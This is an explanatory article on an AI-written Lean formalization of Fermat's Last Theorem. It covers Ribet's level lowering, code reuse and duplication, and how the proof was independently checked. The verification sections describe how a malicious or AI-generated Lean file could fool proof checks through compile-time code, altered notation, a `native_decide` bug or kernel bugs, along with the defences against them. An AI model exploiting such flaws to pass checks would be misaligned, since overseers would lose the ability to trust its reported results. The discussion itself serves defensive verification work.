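The curves of conductor 78 and 26 have the same mod 5 representation and give an example with ℓ = 3. Frob₃ has trace 1 and determinant 3 on this representation, so its eigenvalues modulo 5 are 2 and 4. Since these are different, Frob₃ does not act as a scalar. V therefore can't lie in the torus, and 3 can be removed from the level.

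If ℓ = p, the points of V still extend to the Néron model because ρ̄ is finite flat, and a similar argument removes p. But when ℓ ≡ 1 (mod p), the determinants ℓ and ℓ² agree modulo p, so the fourth step gives no contradiction. A hypothetical solution with exponent 17 could have this problem at ℓ = 103, since 103 = 6 · 17 + 1.

### An auxiliary prime and a Shimura curve

For these primes, Ribet adds a second prime q to the level, uses it to remove ℓ, and then removes q. *Level lowering for GU(1,2)* (2022) calls this the (p,q) switch, after Ribet's names for the two primes. *Level lowering on Siegel modular threefold of paramodular level* (2019) calls the corresponding theorem Ribet's principle.

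The switch compares J₀(ℓqM) with the Jacobian of a Shimura curve. The construction of this curve starts with a quaternion algebra that ramifies at ℓ and q but becomes the ring of 2×2 matrices over the reals. Suitable elements of the algebra therefore act on the upper half-plane, and the Shimura curve is the quotient, a closed surface with no cusps. Its points classify abelian surfaces on which a ring of quaternions acts. Jacquet and Langlands proved that the curve's Hecke eigenvalues are those of the eigenforms of level ℓqM that are new at both ℓ and q.

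Modulo ℓ, the Shimura curve becomes a collection of projective lines that cross one another. In the simplest case, M = 1, the lines correspond to two copies of the set of supersingular curves in characteristic q. Each crossing joins a line from one copy to a line from the other, and corresponds to a supersingular curve in characteristic q together with a subgroup of order ℓ. The crossings of X₀(ℓq) modulo q correspond to the same finite set of pairs.

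Let X be the character group of J₀(ℓq) at q, and let Y be the character group of the Shimura curve's Jacobian at ℓ. Elements of X are combinations of crossings whose coefficients sum to zero, and elements of Y are combinations of crossings that form closed loops in the graph of lines. Y is therefore a subgroup of X. The quotient X/Y is two copies of the character group of J₀(q) at q, up to a finite group that does not matter for irreducible representations.

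The test case in characteristic 11 shows this in miniature. Put q = 11, so that there are four lines, and count the subgroups of order ℓ on the two supersingular curves up to automorphism:

| ℓ | Crossings | Lines | Independent loops | Eigenforms of level 11ℓ new at both primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

For ℓ = 2 the four lines form a chain with no loops, so the Shimura curve has genus 0, and both dimensions of J₀(22) come from level 11. For ℓ = 3 they form a square, whose single loop corresponds to the one new eigenform of level 33.

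### Removing a prime that is 1 modulo p

Now suppose that ρ̄ comes from level ℓM and is unramified at ℓ, that ℓ ≡ 1 (mod p), and that p does not divide ℓM.

1. Choose a prime q, not dividing pℓM, for which Frob_q acts on ρ̄ as complex conjugation does. Chebotarev's theorem provides infinitely many. The matrix of Frob_q has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so its trace is 0 and q ≡ −1 (mod p). For p = 17, such a prime leaves remainder 16, as 67 does.

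2. Raise the level. Both q + 1 and a_q are zero modulo a prime above p, so (q + 1)² − a_q² is zero too. This is the condition for a theorem of Ribet that *Level lowering* (2019) describes, which gives an eigenform of level ℓqM that is new at q and has the same ρ̄.

3. Suppose, for contradiction, that ρ̄ does not come from any eigenform of level qM. Then the quotient of X by Y contributes nothing to ρ̄, and the parts of X and Y that belong to ρ̄ are the same.

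4. Look at J₀(ℓqM) modulo q. Since p does not divide the level, multiplicity one holds, so the points that the Hecke operators single out form just one copy of ρ̄. On the part of this copy inside the torus, Frob_q acts as a multiple of the identity. But on ρ̄ it has the two eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the toric part has dimension at most 1.

5. Look at the Shimura curve's Jacobian modulo ℓ. The curve has reduced to projective lines, so the identity component is entirely a torus. Ribet also shows that, under the assumption in step 3, the component group contributes nothing to ρ̄. Since ρ̄ is unramified at ℓ, a whole copy of it lies in the torus, so the toric part has dimension at least 2.

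6. The dimensions in steps 4 and 5 are those of the same part of X and Y, which is impossible. So ρ̄ comes from an eigenform of level qM, and ℓ has gone.

7. Since q ≡ −1 (mod p) and p is odd, q ≢ 1 (mod p). Mazur's principle now removes q and leaves level M.

Multiplicity one in step 4 is the reason for removing p from the level at the start.

### The p-adic upper half-plane

The description of the Shimura curve modulo ℓ comes from a theorem of Ivan Čerednik and Vladimir Drinfeld. Drinfeld's ℓ-adic upper half-plane Ω consists of the elements of a large field containing the ℓ-adic numbers that are not ℓ-adic numbers, just as the upper and lower half-planes consist of the complex numbers that are not real. By their theorem, the Shimura curve is, after an unramified extension of the ℓ-adic numbers, a quotient of Ω by a discrete group of substitutions. The group comes from the quaternion algebra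 that ramifies at q and over the reals, which is why supersingular curves in characteristic q appear. Tate's description of an elliptic curve with a node is a simpler case of the same idea, with the nonzero numbers in place of Ω and the powers of t in place of the group.

Modulo ℓ, Ω becomes an infinite tree of projective lines. Each line crosses another line at each of its ℓ + 1 points with coordinates in the field with ℓ elements. The quotient by the group is the finite graph from before.

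On Day 9 Claude was planning a construction that used one projective line of this tree and the nearby parts of its neighbours. It first said that this piece of Drinfeld's model was affine, meaning that the values of functions on it determine its points. This can't be right, because the piece contains a complete projective line, and every function on such a line is constant. Claude realized it had confused two models. The corresponding piece of Ω has an affine model, but in that model the central line and the neighbouring parts fit together differently than in Drinfeld's.

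Each crossing corresponds to an annulus in Ω. Early on the same day, Claude worked on a lemma that if a finite group H acts on an annulus and an invariant function behaves like a multiple of z^m, then the order of H divides m. For example, if H consists of the rotations by cube roots of 1, an invariant function can behave like z³ or z⁶ but not z². In the quotient, z³ becomes the coordinate and the crossing becomes three times as thick, just as one of the crossings of X₀(11) has e = 3.

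Claude found a short argument for the case where ℓ does not divide the order of H. For a suitable constant C, f − C has exactly m zeros on some circle, counted with multiplicity. H permutes these zeros, and no element except the identity fixes any of them, so each orbit has size |H| and |H| divides m. Claude called this "a beautiful route" but went back to its earlier plan because the count of zeros was not yet available in Lean.

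These excerpts are good evidence that Claude formalized the argument with Shimura curves and did not find a way around it. One Lean definition Claude mentions has Čerednik's and Drinfeld's names in it. A lemma from the last evening probably belongs to this part too, since Claude's notes on it refer to "QM", the usual abbreviation for quaternionic multiplication. The lemma stated that if rF = rG for two maps F and G between abelian varieties, then F = G. This is true for maps that respect addition, but the lemma didn't require that. If Q is a nonzero point on an elliptic curve with rQ = 0, the maps P ↦ P and P ↦ P + Q are different but become equal after multiplication by r. Claude had approved the lemma as a reviewer. Another agent objected, and about an hour and a half before the end of the run Claude found its mistake and decided to post a correction.

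### A lemma that needed Ribet's theorem

Another agent had estimated that the Day 4 lemma, which provides a ramified prime other than p for the Taylor–Wiles argument, would take days. Claude looked at the idea for its proof:

1. If there were no such prime, the representation would be unramified outside p and finite flat at p.
2. Ribet's theorem would then lower the level all the way to 1.
3. There are no cusp forms of weight 2 and level 1.

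The lemma's proof follows the final argument in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with level 1 in place of level 2. The project had estimated that level lowering would take months, so the lemma would take more than a few days.

For the Frey curve, Claude found a shortcut: the representation ramifies at 2, so there is no need for Ribet's theorem.

However, the shortcut assumes that the representation is modulo the Fermat exponent, while the Taylor–Wiles argument uses representations modulo 3 or 5. In the earlier example with Fermat exponent 19, the mod 3 and mod 5 representations are both unramified at 2. At 3 and 5, the lemma can be proved another way, without modular forms, because Fontaine's work from the 1980s rules out irreducible representations with so little ramification. Anthropic does not say how Claude resolved this.

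### What Claude proved

The platform marked the central level-switching step as proved on Day 8, while other parts of level lowering were still open. That step cannot have relied on Claude's construction with Ω, which Claude was still planning on the evening of Day 9. It may have been the comparison of character groups, with the geometry of the Shimura curve added later. Level lowering as a whole was not finished until Day 11, when the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also completed.

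Ribet's theorem applies to any irreducible mod p representation that comes from an eigenform, with p odd, even if the representation doesn't come from an elliptic curve. Anthropic describes Claude's version as the special case that the argument needs. The last step applies it to the representation of a Frey package's curve modulo the package's exponent. If this representation is irreducible and modular, then it is modular of level 2.

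That statement alone would not be enough for Wiles's lifting argument, which needs level lowering at 3 or 5, sometimes for the second curve in the 3–5 switch. `ModularRepOfLevel` can express neither. The Lean proof therefore probably contains at least one other version, and on Day 4 Claude referred to level-lowering statements in the plural.

Mathematicians use the general theorem beyond Fermat's equation. *Galois theory and torsion points on curves*, which Ribet coauthored, applies it to torsion points on modular curves, where there is no Frey package. Frazer Jarvis and Ali Rajaei extended level lowering to totally real fields, as *Level lowering for GU(1,2)* recounts. A Lean version of these results would have to start from a more general statement than the one Claude needed at level 2, but it could perhaps reuse the models of modular curves, the character groups and the ℓ-adic upper half-plane.

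## What came from Mathlib and earlier projects, and what Claude built

Claude's proof builds on Lean code from Mathlib, the Imperial FLT project and flt-regular. Claude wrote the rest, nearly all of the 13 million lines. The table lists the main items and the part of the argument that uses each.

| Source | Item | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | The final theorem |
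| Mathlib | Proofs for exponents 3 and 4 | Reduction to primes p ≥ 5 |
| Mathlib | Rings, ideals, number fields and other basic algebra | Everywhere |
| Mathlib | Schemes | Modular curves and Jacobians |
| Mathlib | Elliptic curves, given by cubic equations | The Frey curve |
| Mathlib | Cusp forms on Γ₀(N) | The definition of modularity |
| flt-regular | The theorem for regular primes | Exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13 |
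| Imperial FLT project | The opening reduction, with Frey packages | From a counterexample to the Frey curve |
| Imperial FLT project and Claude | Deformation rings and patching | R = T |
| Claude | Hecke algebras | R = T, Mazur's theorem, level lowering |
| Claude | Modular curves and their Jacobians | Mazur's theorem, level lowering |
| Claude | Galois representations of eigenforms | R = T, level lowering |
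| Claude | Néron models | Mazur's theorem, level lowering |
| Claude | Finite flat group schemes and Fontaine's theory | The condition at p on lifts |
| Claude | Tate curves | Ramification at primes with a node |
| Claude | Finiteness theorem for the Eisenstein quotient | Irreducibility of the mod p representation |
| Claude | Frobenius's density theorem | Taylor–Wiles primes |
| Claude | Discrete decomposition and new vectors | Langlands–Tunnell |
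| Claude | Constructions with the ℓ-adic upper half-plane | Level lowering |

### Where Mathlib stops

The Lean definition of modularity shows where Mathlib ends and the new code begins. In the code that Asher reproduces, the eigenform enters through this line:

```lean
∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2, f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧ …
```

Mathlib's `CuspForm` and `CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0` together give the space of weight-2 cusp forms on Γ₀(N). The eigenform condition also needs Hecke operators, and Claude listed Hecke algebras among the things Mathlib lacked. For the elliptic curve, Mathlib provides `WeierstrassCurve`, which stores the coefficients of an equation, and the project adds the Frobenius traces as `apOfModel`.

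Mathlib covers so much mathematics that some of its short names have more than one meaning. On Day 9, according to Anthropic, one of Claude's files failed with "Ambiguous term" errors because it used the short name `Gamma`, which can mean either a group of substitutions similar to Γ₀(N) or Euler's gamma function. Claude had made both available at once. Writing out the full name fixed the errors.

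In algebraic geometry, the new code starts much closer to the foundations. Mathlib defines schemes and many properties of maps between them, but Claude had to construct modular curves, Jacobians and Néron models. The Galois representations of eigenforms come from Jacobians, which need modular curves as schemes, so anyone who wanted only the representations would also need much of the geometry.

Some of Mathlib's number theory exists because of earlier work on Fermat's Last Theorem. For flt-regular, Best and colleagues formalized discriminants, cyclotomic fields (the fields generated by roots of 1) and results on ramification. They also found problems in Mathlib's existing number theory that the library no longer has. Claude could therefore use some of their work through Mathlib as well as through flt-regular.

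### The borrowed files

Claude adapted 106 files from the Imperial FLT project and flt-regular, and the published proof credits them. They make up fewer than one file in 500, but they are more important than their number suggests. The definition `ModularRepOfLevel` uses the Frey package, a structure from Imperial's project, so that structure is part of the argument until it reaches level 2. Without flt-regular, the proof would have no argument for the exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13.

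Claude also reused code from its own failed earlier attempts. Anthropic traces 7% of the non-boilerplate lines to them, which is about 735,000 lines, or roughly a third of the size of Mathlib. This code was still usable because a correct Lean proof stays correct even if the project around it fails.

### Why so much of the code repeats

Ullrich (2026), one of the developers of Lean 4, counted 60,475 Lean files in the proof, on top of 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. He thinks this is probably because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files. At two files each, the 29,511 theorems would account for 59,022 of the files.

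A proof can import the statement of another card, but not the helper lemmas inside that card's proof file. Suppose an agent proves a small fact about polynomials as a helper lemma. Another agent that needs the fact can either post it as a new card, with a description, and wait for a proof, or prove it again in its own file. For a lemma of a few lines, proving it again is quicker. There are about 18 helper lemmas per card, so agents must have faced this choice often.

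About two weeks after the run, Claude gave these figures for the resulting duplication:

- About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files also appear, identically worded, in some other proof file.
- About a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations found elsewhere.
- More than 300 files declare the same basic lemma.

If the first figure holds for the 533,000 helper lemmas, more than 200,000 of them are repeats. The share of copied lines is half as large, probably because the repeated lemmas tend to be short or because agents proved the same statement in different ways.

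Chen and colleagues anticipated the risk of duplication when they designed Prove2Me. Its instructions tell agents to search for an existing theorem before posting a new one, and agents earn credit when other proofs import their statements. But the search uses the descriptions attached to cards, and helper lemmas have no descriptions of their own.

Sharing worked better between cards. On Day 10, Claude had been treating the proof that certain q-expansions have integral coefficients as a fairly large task. A reviewing agent suggested a shortcut, and Claude confirmed that the statement would follow in a few lines from two proved lemmas and a ring the agents had constructed that afternoon.

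Corrections also add cards, because nobody can edit a statement after posting it. In its Day 9 notes, Claude mentions the third edition of one statement and the sixth version of another. At the end of the run, the platform had about 30,300 proved theorems, about 800 more than the final proof uses. Some of the extra theorems may be superseded statements.

The isolation that caused the duplication also made the project's speed possible. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. When dozens of agents edit shared files, they spend much of their time waiting for one another. On Prove2Me, an agent can prove a card without compiling the theorem that needs it, and a new proof does not interrupt the other agents' work.

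Joining the pieces afterwards took extra effort. On the evening the proof was finished, Claude expected that combining the cards into one Lean environment would take about a week of removing duplicates. Names may have been part of the difficulty, since every proof submitted to Prove2Me calls its main theorem `solution`, and Lean does not accept two different theorems with the same full name. The team built the whole tree as a single project two days after the proof was finished. Claude's figures date from after that build, so most of the copied lemmas evidently remained.

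Prove2Me keeps definitions in separate files that any card can import, because two cards about J₀(N) can be combined only if they use the same definition of it. About 1,450 files contain the definitions and everything else besides the statements and proofs. These files are probably the best place to start for anyone who wants to reuse the new mathematics.

### What keeps the code out of Mathlib

Claude judged that the proof could not enter Mathlib as it stands. One reason is duplication, and another is the generated preambles, which make up 31% of the code by size. They switch off some of the lemmas and structures that Lean would otherwise apply automatically, so that a change elsewhere can't alter how a proof runs. This suits a proof that has to compile once, but people who use a library depend on that automation.

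The files also break many of Mathlib's rules on form:

| | Claude's proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files over 1,500 lines, Mathlib's limit | More than 900 | 2 |
| Special limits on computation | In about 11,700 files | 5 lines |
| Explanatory comments | None in the published version | Required for every definition and major theorem |

Lean stops processing a declaration that exceeds a set limit on computation. The proof's general limit is 20 times Lean's default, and some files raise it to 2,000 times the default or remove it. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed them before publication.

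The proof would also take a lot of work to maintain. Upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, 5,672 of which needed individual repairs. Mathlib changes constantly, so anyone who adopted the code would have to make similar repairs repeatedly. Rebuilding the proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard found that this is nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib takes.

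Even well-written code would have to wait for reviewers. Claude cited Mathlib's contribution page, which listed more than 2,600 open pull requests (proposed changes). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the number at around 3,000, with more than 600 active in the review queue. It also reports that Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, thinks reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most such submissions are poor. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI. It also requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody could yet claim to understand all 13 million lines, which have no comments.

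Claude suggested that people could write the missing infrastructure for Mathlib themselves, using Claude's files "as a worked reference rather than a copy". They would be most useful for choosing definitions. There are several ways to construct a Jacobian, for example, and a poor choice may become apparent only after months of work. Claude's construction was good enough to prove the needed case of Mazur's theorem. The code comes with web pages for browsing it, which Buzzard found easier to explore than the Lean files.

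### What Buzzard's project still has to supply

Buzzard wrote in his Xena post that he still had work to do. He had also promised his funder to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which he is still doing, and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He guessed that Anthropic was unlikely to write such a document, because it would consider its job done and had not formalized the modern proof.

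He was more positive about building on AI-written code in general. In a comment to Anthropic, he said such formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", and pointed out that this proof has many layers. The proof is good evidence for this in one respect, since its later parts rest on thousands of theorems that other agents had proved. But those agents all worked on the same platform with the same definitions, so building on the code from outside would be a harder test.

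Buzzard's own project could provide one. Claude's work bears differently on three of the 1980s results that the project assumes in the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*:

- **Mazur's torsion theorem.** The project uses it for the irreducibility step, so in principle it could use Claude's irreducibility theorem instead, with flt-regular for the primes below 17.
- **Cyclic base change.** Claude's Langlands–Tunnell theorem is too narrow to replace this assumption.
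- **Galois representations of Hilbert modular forms.** These forms generalize modular forms from the rationals to certain larger number fields. Claude constructed representations for ordinary eigenforms, and the Hilbert case needs further geometry.

Using Claude's irreducibility theorem would also make the project depend on a very large body of code outside Mathlib, when the goal is to move general results into Mathlib in a form that other people can use. A readable proof of Mazur's full theorem would serve that goal better, though it would take longer.

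### Other places for AI-written mathematics

The code could also go somewhere other than Mathlib. On Prove2Me, a later proof can import any proved card if both use the same versions of Lean and Mathlib, and Chen and colleagues hope that some of the platform's results will eventually be added to Mathlib. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* describes another option, a library called "merely true" that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed. The library would require only that its contents be proved, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation, so Claude's proof already qualifies.

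It is less clear how such a library would age. Before Claude's proof appeared, someone in the Lean community had asked what would happen to a copy of Mathlib if AI kept adding correct but badly written proofs and maintaining them. Their example was the Tate curve, which Claude later built. The upgrade to Lean 4.33 offers a little evidence. The proof still worked afterwards, but about a fifth of its proof files needed individual attention, even though the project was finished and nobody was adding new theorems.

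Tau Ceti aims for a standard between "merely true" and Mathlib's. It is one of three AI projects at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. AI writes the code, people decide what it covers, and the goal is general, reusable mathematics that builds on Mathlib. According to Chen and colleagues, Tau Ceti excludes frontier results, such as those in recent research papers, and each plan has to connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti. General theories of Jacobians or finite flat group schemes would seem to fit these aims better than Claude's special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems.

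Agents could also clean up the proof. Claude agents tidy code, generalize theorems and break up long proofs in *AINTLIB*, a number theory library whose projects include versions of flt-regular and of a library on modular forms. Claude's Fermat proof needs all three kinds of work, on a much larger scale. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced such a clean-up, or a contribution to Mathlib based on the proof.

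## What the checks establish, and how the Lean theorems differ from the published ones

One can read the final theorem of Claude's proof without knowing what an elliptic curve is. In the published code, which Asher reproduces, its name is `fermat_last_theorem`. It concerns four natural numbers n, a, b and c, which in Lean may be 0, and its conclusion is `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`. It has four hypotheses, each with a name that begins with `h`:

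- `hn : 3 ≤ n` is the assumption that the exponent is at least 3. Without it the theorem would be false, since 1¹ + 1¹ = 2¹ and 3² + 4² = 5².
- `ha : 0 < a` and `hb : 0 < b` are the assumptions that a and b are positive. Both are necessary, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ and 1³ + 0³ = 1³.
- `hc : 0 < c` is the assumption that c is positive. It is redundant, because if c were 0, the right side would be 0 and the left side would still be positive.

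The version for nonzero integers follows easily. If n is even, the signs don't affect the nth powers. If n is odd, moving the negative terms to the other side gives an equation of the same form between positive numbers. Mathlib's statement of the theorem uses nonzero natural numbers instead of positive ones, which is equivalent, and Claude's project derives that statement too.

### From separate cards to a single build

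When Prove2Me marked the final card as proved on 17 August, Lean had not yet checked the argument as a whole. The platform compiles each proof separately and gives it only the statements of the cards it uses. It relies on its own records to tell whether those cards have been proved, and a mistake in those records could let a circular argument through. For example, if one card stated 1 = 2, another stated 2 = 3, and each used the other in its proof, both proofs would compile because each equation implies the other.

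Twenty-five minutes after the final card closed, Claude therefore described the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The plan was to recompile every card outside the platform and confirm that each proof matched the statement on its card and used nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms and the cards it declared, and that the dependencies contained no cycles. According to Anthropic, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning.

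A day later the team built the whole tree as one Lean project. Lean does not allow files to import each other in a circle, so this build no longer relied on the platform's records. It was set to fail unless the final theorem rested on exactly three axioms:

- **`propext`**: two propositions that imply each other are equal. For a natural number n, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" count as the same proposition.
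- **`Quot.sound`**: related elements become equal in a quotient. When one forms the integers modulo 4, this axiom makes 3 and 7 equal.
- **`Classical.choice`**: one can obtain an element of any type known to be nonempty. From a proof that a polynomial has a complex root, for instance, one gets a particular root to work with, even if the proof did not construct one.

Lean's library uses all three axioms to prove that every proposition is either true or false. Mathematicians ordinarily reason with them, and Buzzard told Anthropic that the proof has no assumptions "other than the axioms of mathematics".

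### Comparator, nanoda and Buzzard's run

A list of axioms is reliable if the code was not written to mislead. But Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile, so a malicious file could add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or change the notation so that `≠` no longer means "not equal". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends the tool comparator and a second, independent checker.

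The Lean FRO originally developed comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. Someone first writes the theorem in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then does the following:

1. It builds the trusted file and the submitted proof in sandboxes, which restrict what the code can do to the computer, and exports both in a simple format.
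2. It checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement depends on, is the same in both. For Fermat's Last Theorem these include the definitions of natural numbers, addition and powers.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the proof and everything it depends on through Lean's kernel.

Anthropic ran comparator on the released files with a trusted file that imports only Mathlib. The statements matched, the proof used no other axioms, and the kernel accepted the whole replay. Anthropic also ran nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel in Rust, with small published patches that make it faster without changing its rules. Nanoda accepted every declaration.

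Buzzard compiled the code, ran comparator himself and reported in his Xena post that "it checks out". Anthropic had given him access to a large machine, but the code is public, so anyone with similar hardware can repeat the run. He does not mention nanoda in the post.

Comparator's guarantee also requires that nobody has already compiled the submitted proof on the same machine, since malicious code in the proof could then have altered the trusted file. Buzzard says he both compiled the code and ran comparator, but doesn't say whether he compiled it first on the same machine. This would matter only if Claude's files contained code designed to tamper with the check.

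### A false proof that Lean appeared to accept

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presented a very short Lean file that seemed to prove the theorem. The editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. The file worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

The trick depends on the two ways Lean can evaluate an expression. It can unfold definitions step by step, which the kernel can check. Or, with a command called `native_decide`, it can compile the expression to machine code, run it and accept the result. The two methods should always agree, but they disagreed about a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's definition gave the empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original text.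 Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The bug was not in the kernel. Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom stating that the compiled code gave the right answer, so the false proof relied on four axioms instead of three. Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it cannot exploit this bug or any other that depends on compiled code. The single build and comparator would both have rejected a fourth axiom. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide` either, as Kim Morrison pointed out in a Lean community discussion.

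### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more worrying, because a false proof that exploits one can appear to depend on only the standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the weeks around Claude's run, some of them found with the help of AI. One became public on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar released a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`. It exploited the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are types defined recursively through other types, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

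The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that comparator alone would not have stopped this exploit. It and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also record whether nanoda had the same flaws:

| Date of the fix | Flaw in Lean's kernel | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Incomplete checks on nested inductive types | No, but it had another bug that could be exploited in the same file |
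| 21 August | The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | No |
| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | No |
| 21 August | A faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Yes |

The overflow needed at least 18 GB of free memory, and any machine that can build Claude's proof has that much. Checking the proof with nanoda guards against the overflow, because nanoda doesn't use the part of Lean that contained the counter that overflowed. But nanoda accepted the same false proof that Lean's kernel did, so it doesn't guard against the faulty test for propositions.

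The fixes of 21 August came four days after Claude finished. Anthropic says the later Lean version was 4.33 but does not say whether its checks used the patched release, 4.33.1. Its account therefore does not strictly rule out a proof that relies on the last bug in the table.

Claude's proof is very unlikely to use such an exploit. The known exploits were built on purpose, from definitions with no role in ordinary mathematics. Deliberate use would also have produced a quite different proof, because an agent that could derive a contradiction could have proved the final theorem in a few lines on the first day, without Mazur's or Ribet's work.

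Replaying the exported proof through a patched kernel would remove the remaining doubt about the known bugs. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, never had the faulty test. Lean (2026) lists it among several independent kernels, and anyone can submit a new one to a public site that hosts them. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, so each additional kernel makes a shared mistake less likely.

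### False statements caught during the run

Claude's agents sometimes posted false statements. As long as the kernel works correctly, a false statement cannot be proved, and the theorems that depend on it stay open until someone replaces it. Such mistakes therefore waste time but do not endanger the final result. To reduce the wasted time, other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it.

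On the morning of Day 11, Claude reported that it had approved a false lemma in review. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that Claude "had argued instead of computed". Nobody had started proving the lemma yet.

The second example is the lemma from the section on level lowering that cancels a number r from an equation rF = rG between maps. Another agent challenged it that evening. Claude had confused it with the true statement that F and G are equal if F(rP) = G(rP) for every point P. That statement holds because every point is r times another point over a large enough field. About two and a half hours before the challenge, Claude had made the same mistake in its own work and corrected it without help.

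Both lemmas had passed a first review before a second agent caught the mistake in each, so a single review was not reliable. Correcting a false statement could be quick. On Day 9, the whole branch of the proof containing one was finished less than three hours after the error was found.

### Why odd definitions cannot weaken the final theorem

Lean cannot check whether a definition named `IsModular` agrees with what number theorists mean by "modular". This does not matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a definition in Lean is an abbreviation, and the final statement uses none that Claude introduced.

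Suppose, for example, that Claude had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve satisfied the definition. Proving that the Frey curve is modular would then take one line. But the next step uses the curve's modularity to produce an eigenform of level 2, and the loose definition would not help there, so the work skipped earlier would have to be done in that step. If the definition were too strict, the later step would be easier, but it would be harder to prove that the Frey curve is modular. Either way, Lean accepts the final theorem only if both steps are proved with the same definition.

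Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me on the same principle. Usually, people check a project's goal, the definitions it needs and a few major intermediate theorems, and agents can add anything else without human review. In the Fermat run, people wrote only the goal, whose definitions all come from Lean and Mathlib.

A reader who wants to use an intermediate theorem by itself, however, should check what it states before citing it. Its statement may contain many of Claude's definitions, and its name may suggest more than Lean has proved. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit of other AI-written formalizations in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their sources.

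### Asher's audit

On 6 September, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Asher published a comparison of the Lean code with the mathematical literature. For each selected part of a paper, he had one AI agent compare the paper's statements and constructions with the Lean code and report how they corresponded. A second agent checked the report against the paper and the code, questioned apparent mismatches and looked for Lean declarations that the first had missed. Some of the published comparisons include the second agent's corrections.

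The audit had three kinds of finding:

- **Specializations.** Lean proves only the case that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. For instance, its definition of a modular mod p representation covers only Frey curves.
- **Close matches.** The Lean statement says essentially what the paper says.
- **Unresolved correspondences.** Lean and the paper use different definitions, and the audit did not establish that they agree. The definition of a modular elliptic curve by matching coefficients is an example.

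Asher also notes that some Lean results hide constructions behind abstract interfaces. Such a theorem may apply to any object with certain listed properties. To connect it with the object in the paper, a reader must find where Lean constructs that object and proves that it has those properties.

None of the differences that Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error, either in the papers or in Lean. This is weaker evidence than the kernel's check, since the audit covered selected passages and relied on the judgment of AI agents. The agents could also have missed a connecting theorem among the 60,000 files. But the audit examined how the formal statements relate to the published ones, which the kernel cannot do.

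Lean's check confirms that the 1990s strategy works for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it does not confirm every published result in full generality. Claude never had to prove the more general cases, so a mistake in a published proof that affected only those cases would not have stopped Claude.

### The general theorems and Claude's versions

According to Anthropic, the project's documentation warns that none of the results it calls "Ribet", "Wiles", "Mazur" and "Langlands–Tunnell" "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". It also says that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics". The published repository includes a guide to how strong a version of each named result Claude proved.

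| Theorem | General form | Form proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | No solutions in positive whole numbers for any n ≥ 3 | The same |
| Mazur's torsion theorem | A list of the fifteen possible groups of rational torsion points on an elliptic curve over the rationals | The part needed to show that a Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible for p ≥ 17 |
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Every odd, irreducible representation by 2×2 complex matrices with finite solvable image comes from an eigenform of weight 1 | If a Frey curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, it comes from a modular form; a second version is probably for the 3–5 switch |
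| Wiles's theorem | Every semistable elliptic curve over the rationals is modular | The modularity lifting needed for the Frey curve, with "semistable" and "modular" defined for a chosen equation |
| Ribet's theorem | Under suitable conditions, a prime can drop out of the level of any irreducible modular mod p representation | The case needed to bring a Frey curve's mod p representation down to level 2 |

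With the restriction to Frey curves, the modularity statement is vacuously true, because Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no Frey packages exist. One could now deduce from Fermat's Last Theorem in a line or two that every Frey curve's mod p representation is modular of level 2, and also that none is. Neither statement would help anyone study an actual elliptic curve.

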